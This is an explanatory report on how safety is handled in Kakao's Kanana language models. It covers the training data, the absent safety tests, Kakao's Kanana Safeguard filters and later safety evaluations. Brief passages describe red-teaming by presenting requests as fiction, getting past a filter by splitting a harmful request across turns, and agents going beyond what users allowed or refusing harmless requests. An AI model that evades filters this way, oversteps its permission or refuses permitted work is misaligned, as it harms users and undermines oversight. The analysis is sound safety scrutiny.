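# Safety in Kakao's Kanana Technical Report of February 2025

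## What the Kanana report is and which models it describes

*Kanana* (2025) is a technical report by a team at the South Korean internet company Kakao on a family of Korean-English language models. The report mentions safety training once, where it lists 96,000 safety examples among the training data. It reports no safety test of any of the models.

Kakao is best known for the messenger KakaoTalk and says it serves 50 million people (Kakao, 2026). Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface* that the company plans to turn the app into an interface where an AI assistant handles messages, schedules and shopping. Kanana is Kakao's name for its own AI models. The models discussed here are language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, hold a conversation or write code.

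The paper is credited to the Kanana LLM (large language model) Team, and Kakao announced it on 27 February 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Also Joins Open Source AI... Releases Lightweight Model 'Kanana Nano'* (2025), the largest model finished training at the end of 2024, completing a line-up that Kakao first showed at its developer conference in October 2024.

Training a leading model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. The Kanana team says it aimed to keep this cost low by matching models of similar size with a fraction of the computation. Most of the paper describes ways to save computation and reports scores on tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and chat.

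The family has three main models: Kanana Flag (32.5 billion parameters), Kanana Essence (9.8 billion) and Kanana Nano (2.1 billion). Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The team also describes versions for narrower tasks, such as answering from retrieved documents and operating external software.

### How Kakao built the three models

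All three models derive from two that the team trained from scratch, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 26.8 billion. In pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Kakao trained its models on 3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, encyclopedias and example instructions, mainly in English and Korean. The team took all of this text from public sources and none from Kakao's own services. It removed duplicates, anonymized personal information in web pages and used classifiers to select high-quality documents. It mentions no filter for harmful content.

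Pre-training ran in two stages. The first used 2.7 trillion tokens of varied text of moderate quality, and the second used 300 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality text. The team worked out the second mixture on the 8-billion-parameter model, where experiments take less compute, and then applied it unchanged to the bigger one. The smaller model's average score over six benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rose from 46.81 at the end of the first stage to 57.44 at the end of the second.

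The team created Flag and Essence by depth up-scaling the two models, which means adding layers to a trained model and then training it a little more. The 26.8-billion-parameter model became Flag and the 8-billion-parameter model became Essence, each after training on another 200 billion tokens. The gains were modest, with Flag's average score rising from 67.01 to 69.15 and Essence's from 57.44 to 60.10.

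The team made Nano by shrinking the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran a small sample of text through it, measured which internal parts responded most strongly, and removed the less important ones, a step called pruning. Pruning damages the model, so the team followed it with distillation, which trains the smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that the original 8-billion model gives to each possible next token. Removing too much at once did lasting harm, so the team shrank the model in steps, first to 4.5 billion parameters and then to 2.1 billion. After 300 billion tokens of distillation, the result scored 50.06 on average, compared with 43.13 for a model of the same design that the team trained from scratch on ten times as much text.

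The order of these steps matters for safety. Pruning and distillation came before the phase that introduced the safety examples, so the model Nano learned from had not yet been through that phase either.

### The computing cost, and what it bought

The team estimates training cost with a common rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The answer is a count of basic arithmetic operations. Flag needs two terms, because it spent most of its training as a smaller model:

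6 × 26.8 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

6 × 32.5 billion × 0.2 trillion ≈ 0.4 × 10²³

The sum is about 5.2 × 10²³ operations. The team puts the saving from depth up-scaling at 11.06 percent, compared with training Flag and Essence at full size from the start. I get exactly that percentage when I calculate both models as above and compare them with full-size training on 3 trillion tokens, which supports this reading of the rule.

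The same rule gives rough estimates of training compute for the competing models whose token counts the team lists. The last column shows scores on KMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Korean.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (approx.) | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag | 32.5B | 3.2T | 5.2 × 10²³ | 62.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10²³ | 41.02 |
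| EXAONE 3.5 32B (LG) | 32B | 6.5T | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 46.36 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 27B | 13T | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 51.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 32B | 18T | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 63.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 53.00 |

Kakao's announcement said it had cut training costs by more than half compared with models of similar size. These figures support that claim for Flag, even against EXAONE, which took the least compute to train among the models near Flag's size. The figure for Nano needs more care because the team counts only the training of the small model and leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train its teacher, the 8-billion-parameter model. By the rule, Nano's own distillation took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations.

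The scores date from early 2025 and compare Kanana mostly with models from 2024, so they don't show how it would rank now. At the time, Flag was very strong in Korean. On HAE-RAE, a test of knowledge specific to Korea, it scored 90.47, compared with 75.16 for Qwen2.5 32B and 76.35 for Llama 3.1 70B. Its weak spot was mathematics, as the team acknowledges. On the MATH benchmark, the chat version of Flag scored 57.82, compared with 81.90 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B. The team also mistakenly writes that Flag outperforms Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, the English counterpart of KMMLU. In the paper's own table, Llama scores 78.93 and Flag 77.68.

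### What Kakao released

Kakao published weights only for the smallest size. Kakao's *Kanana Nano 2.1B* (2025), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds a base model, an instruct model and an embedding model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow requests. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that a search system can find passages with similar meaning. It does not write answers, so questions about harmful answers hardly arise for it.

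The original model card (the page of documentation that accompanies a release) is Kakao's *kanana-nano-2.1b-base* (2025). Kakao licenses the models under CC-BY-NC-4.0, which lets anyone use, change and share them non-commercially with attribution. The card has no section on safety. Its introduction also lists a function-calling model and a document-retrieval model as released, but neither appears in the collection or in the paper's list of releases.

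"Open weights" describes the release more exactly than "open source", the term used in press coverage, because Kakao banned commercial use. Kakao dropped that ban for the next generation, Kanana 1.5, which it released in May 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Kakao, 2025). By July 2026, it had moved on to small models of a second series (Kakao, *kanana 2 1.3b base*, 2026).

Releasing a model's weights matters for safety because the developer gives up some control over how the model is used. A company that offers a model only through its own app can screen requests, block answers, watch for abuse and replace the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are open, it can do none of this for copies that others run. A licence can forbid some uses, but people can still break it. The weights of the Nano base model are a single 4.17-gigabyte file on Kakao's page, small enough for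 an ordinary laptop, and Kakao recommended Nano for use directly on devices.

Anyone with the weights can also retrain them. In *ActionModel v5*, Chaerin Lee retrained the Nano instruct model, adding a small set of extra weights, to plan and carry out clicks on Korean web pages. Open release is meant to allow such changes, but this one turned a model that answers questions into one that operates a user interface, and Kakao's team reports no tests of that use. Retraining can also weaken behavior that a model learned earlier, including refusing dangerous requests.

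The base model has had no safety fine-tuning, so there is none to remove or bypass. The team mixed some example instructions into the end of pre-training but does not say whether any of them concerned safety. Any effect the 96,000 safety examples had was in the instruct models.

One advantage of releasing Nano's weights is that outside researchers can test the model without asking Kakao's permission. They can't do this with Flag or Essence, because Kakao didn't release those weights.

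### Training and testing terms

Turning a base model into an instruct model takes several training steps, and each can include safety training data, which are examples meant to teach the model how to answer harmful or sensitive requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to give similar ones. A safety example might pair a request for help stalking someone with a refusal.

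The next stage is preference optimization, in which the model trains on pairs of answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. Kakao's team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one while comparing the model with a frozen earlier copy to keep it from drifting too far. The team first used pairs it had collected beforehand, then formed new pairs from answers the model wrote during training.

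To judge the fresh answers, the team trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The team assumed the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that links scores to preferences. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 percent. The scores shape the final model, so if the reward model scores a charming but harmful answer highly, training will push the final model towards such answers.

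A safety evaluation measures how often the finished model gives harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe answers, which none of these steps does. A simple one gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the unsafe replies. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to draw unsafe answers out of the model, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that draw an unsafe answer. If 50 out of 1,000 such requests succeed, the rate is 5 percent, and a lower rate is safer. The rate depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, so rates from different sets of attacks are hard to compare.

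Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. Kakao's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge for its chat benchmarks. LLM judges can also grade answers for safety, but they make mistakes.

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags the unsafe ones. It can make a product safer without changing the main model, but only if someone installs it, and people who download Nano's weights don't have to.

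*Kanana* is a technical report, a developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. Such a report may or may not cover safety. A safety framework is a separate kind of document that describes which AI risks a company watches for and what it does about them, and it does not depend on any one model. A company can have a safety framework without publishing safety results for a particular model, or the reverse. *Kanana* gives no safety results, and it is unclear from this whether Kakao tested the models and left the results out or did not test them.

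## What the report says about safety, and what it does not test

Kakao's Kanana Technical Report describes training the models on safety examples, but it does not report any measurements of how safely they behave or claim that they are safe.

### The safety data

*Kanana* describes its safety data only by size and four themes. For fine-tuning, the team collected about 1.2 million examples in English and Korean: 492,000 for code, 260,000 for mathematics, 230,000 for instruction following, 120,000 for general chat and 96,000 for safety. Safety is the smallest part, at 8 percent. Its prompts concern ethics, privacy, toxicity and bias. The team doesn't mention weapons, cybercrime or self-harm, but it writes that the data "includes" the four themes, so there may be others.

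Safety makes up 8 percent of the examples but may make up less of the text, because refusals tend to be shorter than programs. In fine-tuning, a model usually learns from every token of an answer, so longer answers have more influence. If safety answers averaged 50 tokens and all others 400, safety would supply only about 1 percent of the answer text. Kakao gives no lengths, so these figures are only an illustration. A small share doesn't show that Kakao neglected safety, since learning to decline a dangerous request may take far fewer examples than learning to program.

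The team took prompts for the whole fine-tuning set from public datasets and human contributors, but it doesn't name the datasets or say which of them supplied the safety prompts. It also doesn't say who or what wrote the answers. If another language model wrote them, Kanana would have learned that model's standard for a safe answer. The team doesn't give the split between English and Korean safety examples either, and a model trained mostly on English ones might well miss a Korean slur.

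The biggest gap is that the report doesn't give the answer policy, meaning the rules for what counts as a good answer to a risky request. If a user asks how to find out where a former partner lives, one policy would have the model refuse outright, while another would have it explain the legal routes, such as going through a court, but withhold advice on tracking someone. Either answer could appear in a dataset under "privacy", but the two would produce quite different assistants. The report includes no example from the safety data, so readers can't tell which kind of assistant Kakao wanted.

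### Safety in each training step

Kakao left data from its own services out of pre-training, which should have kept private KakaoTalk messages out of the models. The team also anonymized web pages, but this is harder to judge because it doesn't say which kinds of personal information it removed or how much the filter missed. It also reports no test of whether the models repeat personal details from their training text.

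Kakao also built its models with the architecture and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, but used neither that model's weights nor its outputs. So any safety behavior in Kanana had to come from Kakao's own data.

The team certainly used the 96,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning. It says it used the full dataset for each domain, so it didn't drop any of the safety examples it had collected.

The team built the preference pairs for the later steps from a subset of its data, which it balanced across the domains. The paper charts the resulting mix, but the text doesn't explain what "balanced" meant or who ranked the answers. The team's use of the word "each" when describing the domains suggests that the subset included safety pairs.

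The reward model learned from these pairs and from additional public preference data. The team trained several candidates and chose between them with a procedure called best-of-N. The chat model writes N answers to a request, each candidate picks the answer it scores highest, and a benchmark's judge grades that answer. The team kept the candidate whose picks received the best grades.

This procedure selects for whatever the benchmarks measure. Suppose one candidate reward model picks excellent chat answers but scores help with a crime above a refusal, while another scores the refusal higher but picks slightly worse chat answers. If the benchmarks contain no harmful requests, the team would choose the first candidate and miss the problem. The team doesn't name the benchmarks it used here, but says it wanted a reward model in line with "the benchmark evaluation criteria", and none of the benchmarks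 it reports is a safety test.

Offline DPO, the next step, trained the chat model directly on the preference pairs. The standard DPO formula shows where safety could enter. For a better answer A and a worse answer B, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(B) / P₀(B)) ] )

P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the frozen earlier copy gives it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. Training makes whichever answer in a pair is labeled as better more likely, whether that is a refusal or instructions for stalking. The effect on safety therefore depends on the pairs, and Kakao shows none of them.

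In online DPO, the reward model judged the chat model's own new answers, so any blind spot in the reward model could pass into the chat model. The team left the frozen copy as it was after offline DPO, because updating it made answers grow too long. This may also have helped preserve whatever caution the model had learned by then, along with any bad habits. The team doesn't say whether online DPO included risky requests.

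The Kanana report states that preference optimization was meant to improve benchmark performance. It gives the model's average benchmark score, which rose at each step, and sample answers to two prompts from each stage. One prompt is a Korean joke about what one plus one makes, and the other asks the model to rewrite some dates in a different format. After fine-tuning, the model answered the date prompt by writing a program, but after online DPO it gave the dates directly. The later answer is a real improvement in style, but neither prompt gives the model any reason to refuse.

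### What the benchmarks measure

The team tested its instruct models on twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Task | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, LogicKor, KoMT-Bench, WildBench | Open-ended chat in English or Korean | Answers that GPT-4o rates highly |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit | Meeting the conditions |
| MMLU, KMMLU, HAE-RAE | Multiple-choice questions, some specific to Korea | Choosing the right option |
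| HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Short programming tasks | Code that passes automatic checks |
| GSM8K, MATH | Mathematics problems | The right final answer |

None of the report's benchmarks measures how often a model gives harmful answers, treats groups of people unfairly or refuses when it should. MMLU includes questions about ethics, but a model can answer these correctly and still write a threatening letter on request. A chat judge might mark down an offensive reply, but only if a prompt led the model to write one.

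The twelve benchmarks can detect extreme overcaution, but not too little caution. If Flag were retrained to help with every harmful request and otherwise behave as before, all twelve scores could stay the same. A model that refused ordinary questions, however, would lose points on nearly every test.

The closest thing to a safety result in *Kanana* concerns a special version of Essence that answers from retrieved documents. The team measured its grounding, meaning how faithfully its answers follow the supplied text. For Korean, the team built its own benchmark of 115 hand-made examples, on which the ordinary chat model scored 32.63 for grounding. Fine-tuning for the task raised this to 59.29 and DPO to 65.33, but helpfulness fell from 55.86 to 52.67. Merging the specialized model with the ordinary one then raised helpfulness to 57.32 but lowered grounding by about eight points, to 57.38.

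Grounding is faithfulness to a given text, whatever that text contains. It matters for reliability because invented facts can mislead people, but a perfectly grounded summary of a racist pamphlet repeats the pamphlet's claims. The scores also come from one specialized model that Kakao didn't release, so they don't measure the chat models. Kakao published figures on the trade-off between helpfulness and grounding, but none on the trade-off between helpfulness and caution.

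The test of function calling, in which a model operates external software, also resembles a safety test but isn't one. Kakao's benchmark for this has 45 conversations, and some of them check whether the model responds properly when no available function fits the request. A safety test would instead check whether the model declines a request that it is able to carry out.

### The data-removal experiment

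The team ran an experiment, called an ablation, that could have shown what the safety examples achieved. They fine-tuned the model several times, leaving out one kind of data each time, and compared the results with a model trained on all the data. A score of 1.00 in the table means no change from the model trained on all the data.

| Data left out | MT-Bench | IFEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | GSM8K | MATH |
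|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Code | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Removing code data lowers the coding scores by about a third, and removing mathematics data lowers the mathematics scores by about 40 percent. The team concludes that each kind of data is crucial in its own domain and does not hurt performance in others.

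The experiment supports neither half of that conclusion for safety. The report gives no results for a run without the safety data, and even if it did, none of the six tests would have measured the data's safety benefit. That would have required a seventh measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

It is also unknown whether the safety data made the model worse in other ways. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Extra data may also lower scores on other tasks. In the table, leaving out the instruction-following data raised the MATH score by 7 percent and HumanEval+ by 6 percent. These gains may be noise, since the team reports no repeated runs. If they are real, the instruction-following data slightly hurt performance in math and coding, and the safety data might have done the same.

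In the conclusion, the team acknowledges weaknesses in the small models and in mathematics. It plans to work on both, study how performance grows with scale, and add more languages. It does not list safety as a weakness or as future work.

### What the silence can and cannot show

Kakao published no safety results. We can conclude from this that it ran no safety tests only if we assume that the Kanana team would have known about any tests and would have put the results in the technical report.

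The team that built the models probably knew about any tests run during training, but it may not have known about any checks another department ran before a product launch. Kakao already had a safety framework in 2024, so some of its work on AI risk may have happened elsewhere.

The assumption about publication is weaker, because the team left out a lot besides safety results. *Thunder-LLM* (2025), a paper on adapting language models to Korean, criticizes Kakao for not fully disclosing how it trained Kanana. Kakao also lists a separate blog post on Kanana's post-training, so the Kanana report isn't its only account of the work.

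The strength of the missing safety results as evidence that the team had none depends on *p*, the chance that a team with such results would publish them in a paper like this one. Finding no results multiplies the odds that the team had any by 1 − *p*. If we start with a 50 percent chance that it had results, that chance falls to 9 percent when *p* is 90 percent and 33 percent when *p* is 50 percent. When *p* is 20 percent, it falls only to 44 percent, so reading the paper barely changes the estimate.

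There are three plausible explanations for the report's silence on safety testing. One is that Kakao didn't test the models for safety. The best evidence for this is that the team used benchmark scores to judge the data mix, choose the reward model and track each stage of training, and a safety score would have been useful for all three. Later events also fit this explanation, though loosely. In August 2026 Kakao published safety scores for two small Kanana-2 models, using a Korean test that covers 35 categories of risk, according to Edaily. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao called this a starting point from which to "further expand" routine testing before release. "Starting point" suggests that such tests were new, although "further expand" suggests that some already existed.

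Another possible explanation is that Kakao tested the models and kept the results private, though there is no direct evidence of this. A company that gathers 96,000 safety examples presumably wants to know whether they worked, and it could do a crude check with little effort by sending the model a few hundred harmful requests and reading the replies. It might withhold the results because poor scores are embarrassing and detailed ones can show attackers where a model is weak. But the team was quite open about other weaknesses, including poor mathematics scores, and it published results from a benchmark it had built for internal use.

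The third explanation is that the team considered safety results out of scope. The paper's title describes the models as compute-efficient, and Kakao's announcement of the paper highlighted performance, lower training costs and the open release of Nano. The Asia Business Daily likewise described a paper about model structure, training methods and benchmark results. However, the paper also covers document retrieval and function calling, which have little to do with saving computation, and some other Korean developers include safety results in their technical reports. Scope would explain why the results are missing from the paper, but not whether Kakao tested the models for safety.

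The team seems somewhat more likely to have run no safety tests during development than to have run a full set and not published the results, because none of the decisions it describes used safety scores. This is still a guess, and a weaker one for the finished models, which someone outside the team could have tested. It is more certain that the paper's published evidence does not show whether the safety training worked.

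## Kakao's safety documents and tests outside the report

Kakao has published far more about AI safety outside the Kanana report than in it. This includes a company-wide safety framework, three filter models and test results for later Kanana models. None of this material gives a safety score for the February 2025 models, although some of it raises the likelihood that Kakao checked them privately.

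### The Kakao AI Safety Initiative

Kakao announced its safety framework, the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, at its developer conference in October 2024, four months before the Kanana report. The report doesn't mention the framework. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, the initiative consists of ethical principles, a risk management cycle and a governance system.

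Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* lists ten principles, including non-discrimination, privacy and preventing people from depending too much on AI. These principles are too broad to settle hard cases, such as whether a chatbot should help someone find a former partner's address.

The risk management cycle has three steps: identify a risk, assess it and respond to it. Staff should repeat these steps during design, testing, release and later updates. They class a risk as technical if the AI causes it and as ethical if a person does. If a chatbot invents the dose of a medicine, that would presumably be a technical risk, while a user asking it for a scam email would be an ethical one. Staff use the assessment to decide which risks to address first. For the invented dose, they might make the chatbot refer such questions to a pharmacist, then check it again after the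 next update.

Kakao's AI safety governance has three levels: a dedicated AI Safety team, a committee for company-wide risk and the company's highest decision-making body. 박 (2026) describes how a review works in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*, an article for ZDNet Korea. The AI Safety team tells a service's developers which risks it expects, and they change the service. Once the risk is acceptable, the team reports upwards, and the company-wide risk committee approves the release. Kakao finds it hard to put every service through this process, so it also gives developers guidelines and a checklist.

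The framework already existed when Kakao finished its largest Kanana model at the end of 2024. It applies to testing and deployment, so someone at Kakao may well have reviewed the models before Nano's release. But such a review need not involve any measurement. Kakao's checklist covers whether developers considered seven items, such as bias and transparency, at each of four stages of development. A team could complete it without sending the model any harmful requests. Kakao's description of the framework also includes no minimum safety score for release.

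The ZDNet Korea article contains better evidence of private testing. Before Kakao built an automated platform for safety tests, which it was using by August 2026, its staff sent benchmark prompts to models, collected the answers and scored the risks by hand. 박 doesn't say when the manual tests began or which models they covered, so they may have started after the Kanana report.

### The Kanana Safeguard filters

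In a press release of 27 May 2025, Kakao (2025) announced Kanana Safeguard, a set of three guardrail models released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Model | Parameters | What it reads | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | 8B | Users' requests and AI answers | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Safeguard-Siren | 8B | Users' requests | Age-restricted content, requests for professional advice, personal information, intellectual property |
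| Safeguard-Prompt | 2.1B | Users' requests | Attempts to override or extract an AI system's instructions |

Each model returns a single token, which either marks the text as safe or gives the code of a risk category. Generating one token is fast and takes little compute, which matters when a service has to check every message.

The main model judges an answer together with the request. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* gives the example of a user who asks how to steal a friend's belongings. The exchange is unsafe if the chatbot suggests slipping the item into a bag while the friend is away, and safe if it refuses or explains that theft is illegal and betrays people's trust. This example shows more about what Kakao considers a good answer than the four themes in the Kanana report do. Kakao doesn't say whether it applied the same standard to the 96,000 safety examples.

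Siren checks only the user's request, because some questions are risky whatever the answer. If a user asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, will disinfect a cut, Siren flags the question as a request for expert advice before the chatbot can give incorrect medical advice.

Kakao made most of the training data itself but also used some public data. Professional labelers wrote examples, and the team varied these by altering them and adding noise like that from typing errors. According to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary on the model-hosting site Featherless, the main model's data also included safe answers to harmful questions. Without these, the model might learn to flag any conversation that mentions a crime.

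The Prompt model was harder to train because the team found no suitable Korean collection of attacks. The team first asked a language model to translate foreign attacks, but they worked on that model too, and it stopped translating properly. The team then switched to conventional machine translation. Some of the translated prompts were no longer attacks, so the team used a language model to find them, then retranslated or deleted them. The foreign datasets also had few prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions, so experts wrote some and a language model generated more.

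### How well the filters work

Kakao measured the filters with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The main model had an F1 score of 0.946 out of a possible 1 on an internal Korean test set, ahead of GPT-4o and filters from Meta and Google. For Siren, the Featherless summary *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* gives 0.926, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for Google's ShieldGemma. Siren's lead over the Meta and Google filters is partly due to differing definitions of risk, since Kakao tested them on its own categories, some of which follow Korean law. Kakao's account of the Prompt model describes its strengths but gives no F1 score.

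A high F1 score on a test set can still mean many false alarms in use. If half the test items are unsafe and the main model's precision and recall are both 0.946, it misses about 5 percent of unsafe items and wrongly flags about 5 percent of safe ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 real messages were unsafe, the model would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 535 harmless messages, so 85 percent of its warnings would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because Kakao doesn't publish what share of its test set is unsafe.

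Korean idioms are one likely source of false alarms. MarkrAI, which built the rival filter *K-SafeGuard (ksafeguard-8b)* on a Kanana 1.5 model, warns that Korean filters often block harmless phrases such as "drug gimbap", meaning rice rolls so tasty they are addictive. MarkrAI blames training data translated from English. Kakao's largely original data should help with this.

Kakao warns that a "safe" verdict means only that the text falls outside the filter's categories. Political manipulation, for example, has no category of its own. The main model also doesn't follow a conversation over several turns, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, so a user might get past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

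The filters don't protect a copy of Nano that someone runs without them, and installing them alongside it is awkward because Nano is meant for use on devices and the main filter is almost four times its size. The Prompt model is much smaller, but only the main model judges answers, according to *kanana safeguard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation. Kakao tuned the Prompt model to let some attacks through rather than block ordinary users, because the main model could still catch a harmful answer. Someone who installs only the Prompt model loses this second check.

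Kakao built the filters on its own Kanana models, so the filters' scores suggest that a Kanana model can learn to recognize harmful text, but they don't measure whether the chat models avoid writing it.

### The government's evaluation

On 29 December 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published the country's first safety evaluation of an AI model. The model was Kanana Essence 1.5, from the generation after the one in the Kanana report. In *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*, Kim (2026) attributes the evaluation to the ministry, the state-run AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which sets standards and tests technology.

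According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the evaluators used South Korea's own tools, and Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. Neither MLex nor Kim gives the scores. The ranking alone is weak evidence of how safe Kanana is, because a model can rank first whether it answers 5 percent or 40 percent of harmful requests.

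Both competitors were about a year and a half old by then, and Llama 3.1 was probably easy to beat. In *AssurAI*, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on a new Korean safety benchmark, with scores from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). Llama 3.1 came last with 3.30, behind a Mistral model (3.79), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3.87) and LG's EXAONE 3.5 (3.90). A lead over EXAONE would have been more impressive and would have compared Kakao with a Korean competitor.

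Still, this is the only published safety result for a Kanana model from outside Kakao. It is also a rare published result from the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated since January 2025, with the kinds of test but no detailed results (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, ZDNet Korea). Kanana was the exception because the institute had already announced that evaluation with the TTA.

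The institute began to change its approach in June 2026, when it published a detailed report, written with its counterpart in Singapore, on AI agents that leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by reading files and sending messages. The report labels the tested models A, B and C. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute would publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company concerned refused. That condition could skew the published results, since companies that perform poorly have the most reason to refuse.

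Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported in August 2026 that the institute had also never tested a model before its release, and that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for doing so.

Kakao may be the first company to change this. On 28 September 2026 it signed an agreement with the institute. *카카오-AI안전연, AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축 MOU 체결* (고, 2026) describes three phases. The institute will first test Kakao's language models before and after release, then AI agents and models that handle images or sound. Finally, the two will develop testing tools together. Kakao supplies the models and computing infrastructure, the institute runs the tests, and they review the results jointly. The article mentions no commitment to publish the results.

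### Kakao's own test of Kanana-2

Kakao published its first detailed safety scores on 18 August 2026, for two small chat models with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. Kakao's *kanana-2-1.3b-instruct* (2026) gives the models' release date as 27 July. Kakao tested them on the text portion of AssurAI, the benchmark on which Llama 3.1 had come last.

AssurAI covers 35 kinds of risk, from help with weapons and child sexual abuse to fraud, political persuasion and overreliance on AI. It adapts 30 of them from one international list and five from another, selected because they matter in Korea and test items could be written for them. Experts wrote the first tenth of the items, and crowdworkers produced the rest using those as examples. Three people independently labeled each item.

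The 9,560 text items come in eight formats. Some just ask a risky question, while others give the model a role to play or steer a conversation towards a dangerous topic over several turns. Across text, images, video and audio, discriminatory activities have 1,000 items and privacy violations have 900, far more than the other risks, so these two weigh heavily in an average over all items.

Kakao sorted the 35 risks into five groups and had an LLM judge score the answers. The Asia Business Daily reported these overall scores. Each row includes competitors of similar size.

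| Size class | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Neither The Asia Business Daily nor Kim explains how Kakao calculated the 0.70. It could be the share of answers that the judge considered safe, in which case the models failed on 30 percent of the items. It could also be an average on the benchmark's five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.70 would then correspond to 3.8 points:

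(3.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.70

An average of 3.8 can describe very different models. One model might have 80 percent of its answers rated 4 and the rest rated 3, with no dangerous answers. Another might have 70 percent rated 5, the highest rating, and 30 percent rated 1, the lowest, which would mean it regularly gives dangerous answers. On this reading, the four older models that Lim and colleagues tested would range from about 0.58 to 0.73, so 0.70 would be an ordinary score. The comparison is rough because Kakao may have used a different judge and different weights.

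The results by risk group are more mixed than the overall scores. Kim reports that the 1.3B model did well on crime and illegal activities, while the 3B model beat its competitors on sexual content and child protection and on rights violations. Kim doesn't claim a lead for either model on violence or social risks.

Kakao's lead over Qwen is clear, but its lead over Gemma in the smaller class is only 0.02. With 9,560 items, that gap probably isn't due to chance in the choice of items. A slight bias in the judge toward one model's style of refusal could explain it, and so could the weights Kakao chose for the five groups.

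Kakao also helped build the benchmark. Three of its staff co-wrote *AssurAI*, including Kim Kyunghoon, the AI safety leader who commented on the Kanana-2 results for the company. While the benchmark was in development, Kakao tried it on its commercial models and sent back what it learned. There is no sign that Kakao trained Kanana-2 on the test items, but it knew the test well, and Google and Alibaba had no part in making it. The trial also means Kakao had safety results for some of its models by November 2025. *AssurAI* doesn't include those results or name the models.

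A model that refused everything would probably also do well on a scale from risky to safe. To rule out overcaution, readers would need Kakao to report how often Kanana-2 refuses harmless requests.

### Agents

In October 2026 Kakao presented a second version of its AI Safety Initiative, which focuses on agents. It divides their risks into three types, five risks and twelve more specific ones, and Kakao is writing a test scenario for each. Kim Kyunghoon explained that checking what the model says is enough for a chatbot, but an agent needs to be checked at every step to see whether it has gone beyond what the user allowed. For example, an agent asked to find a restaurant shouldn't also pay a deposit.

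Kakao promised to build these checks and add them to its services as soon as possible, so they weren't yet in general use. Twenty months earlier, the Kanana report had described a model for operating external software.

### Do the later results apply to the 2025 models?

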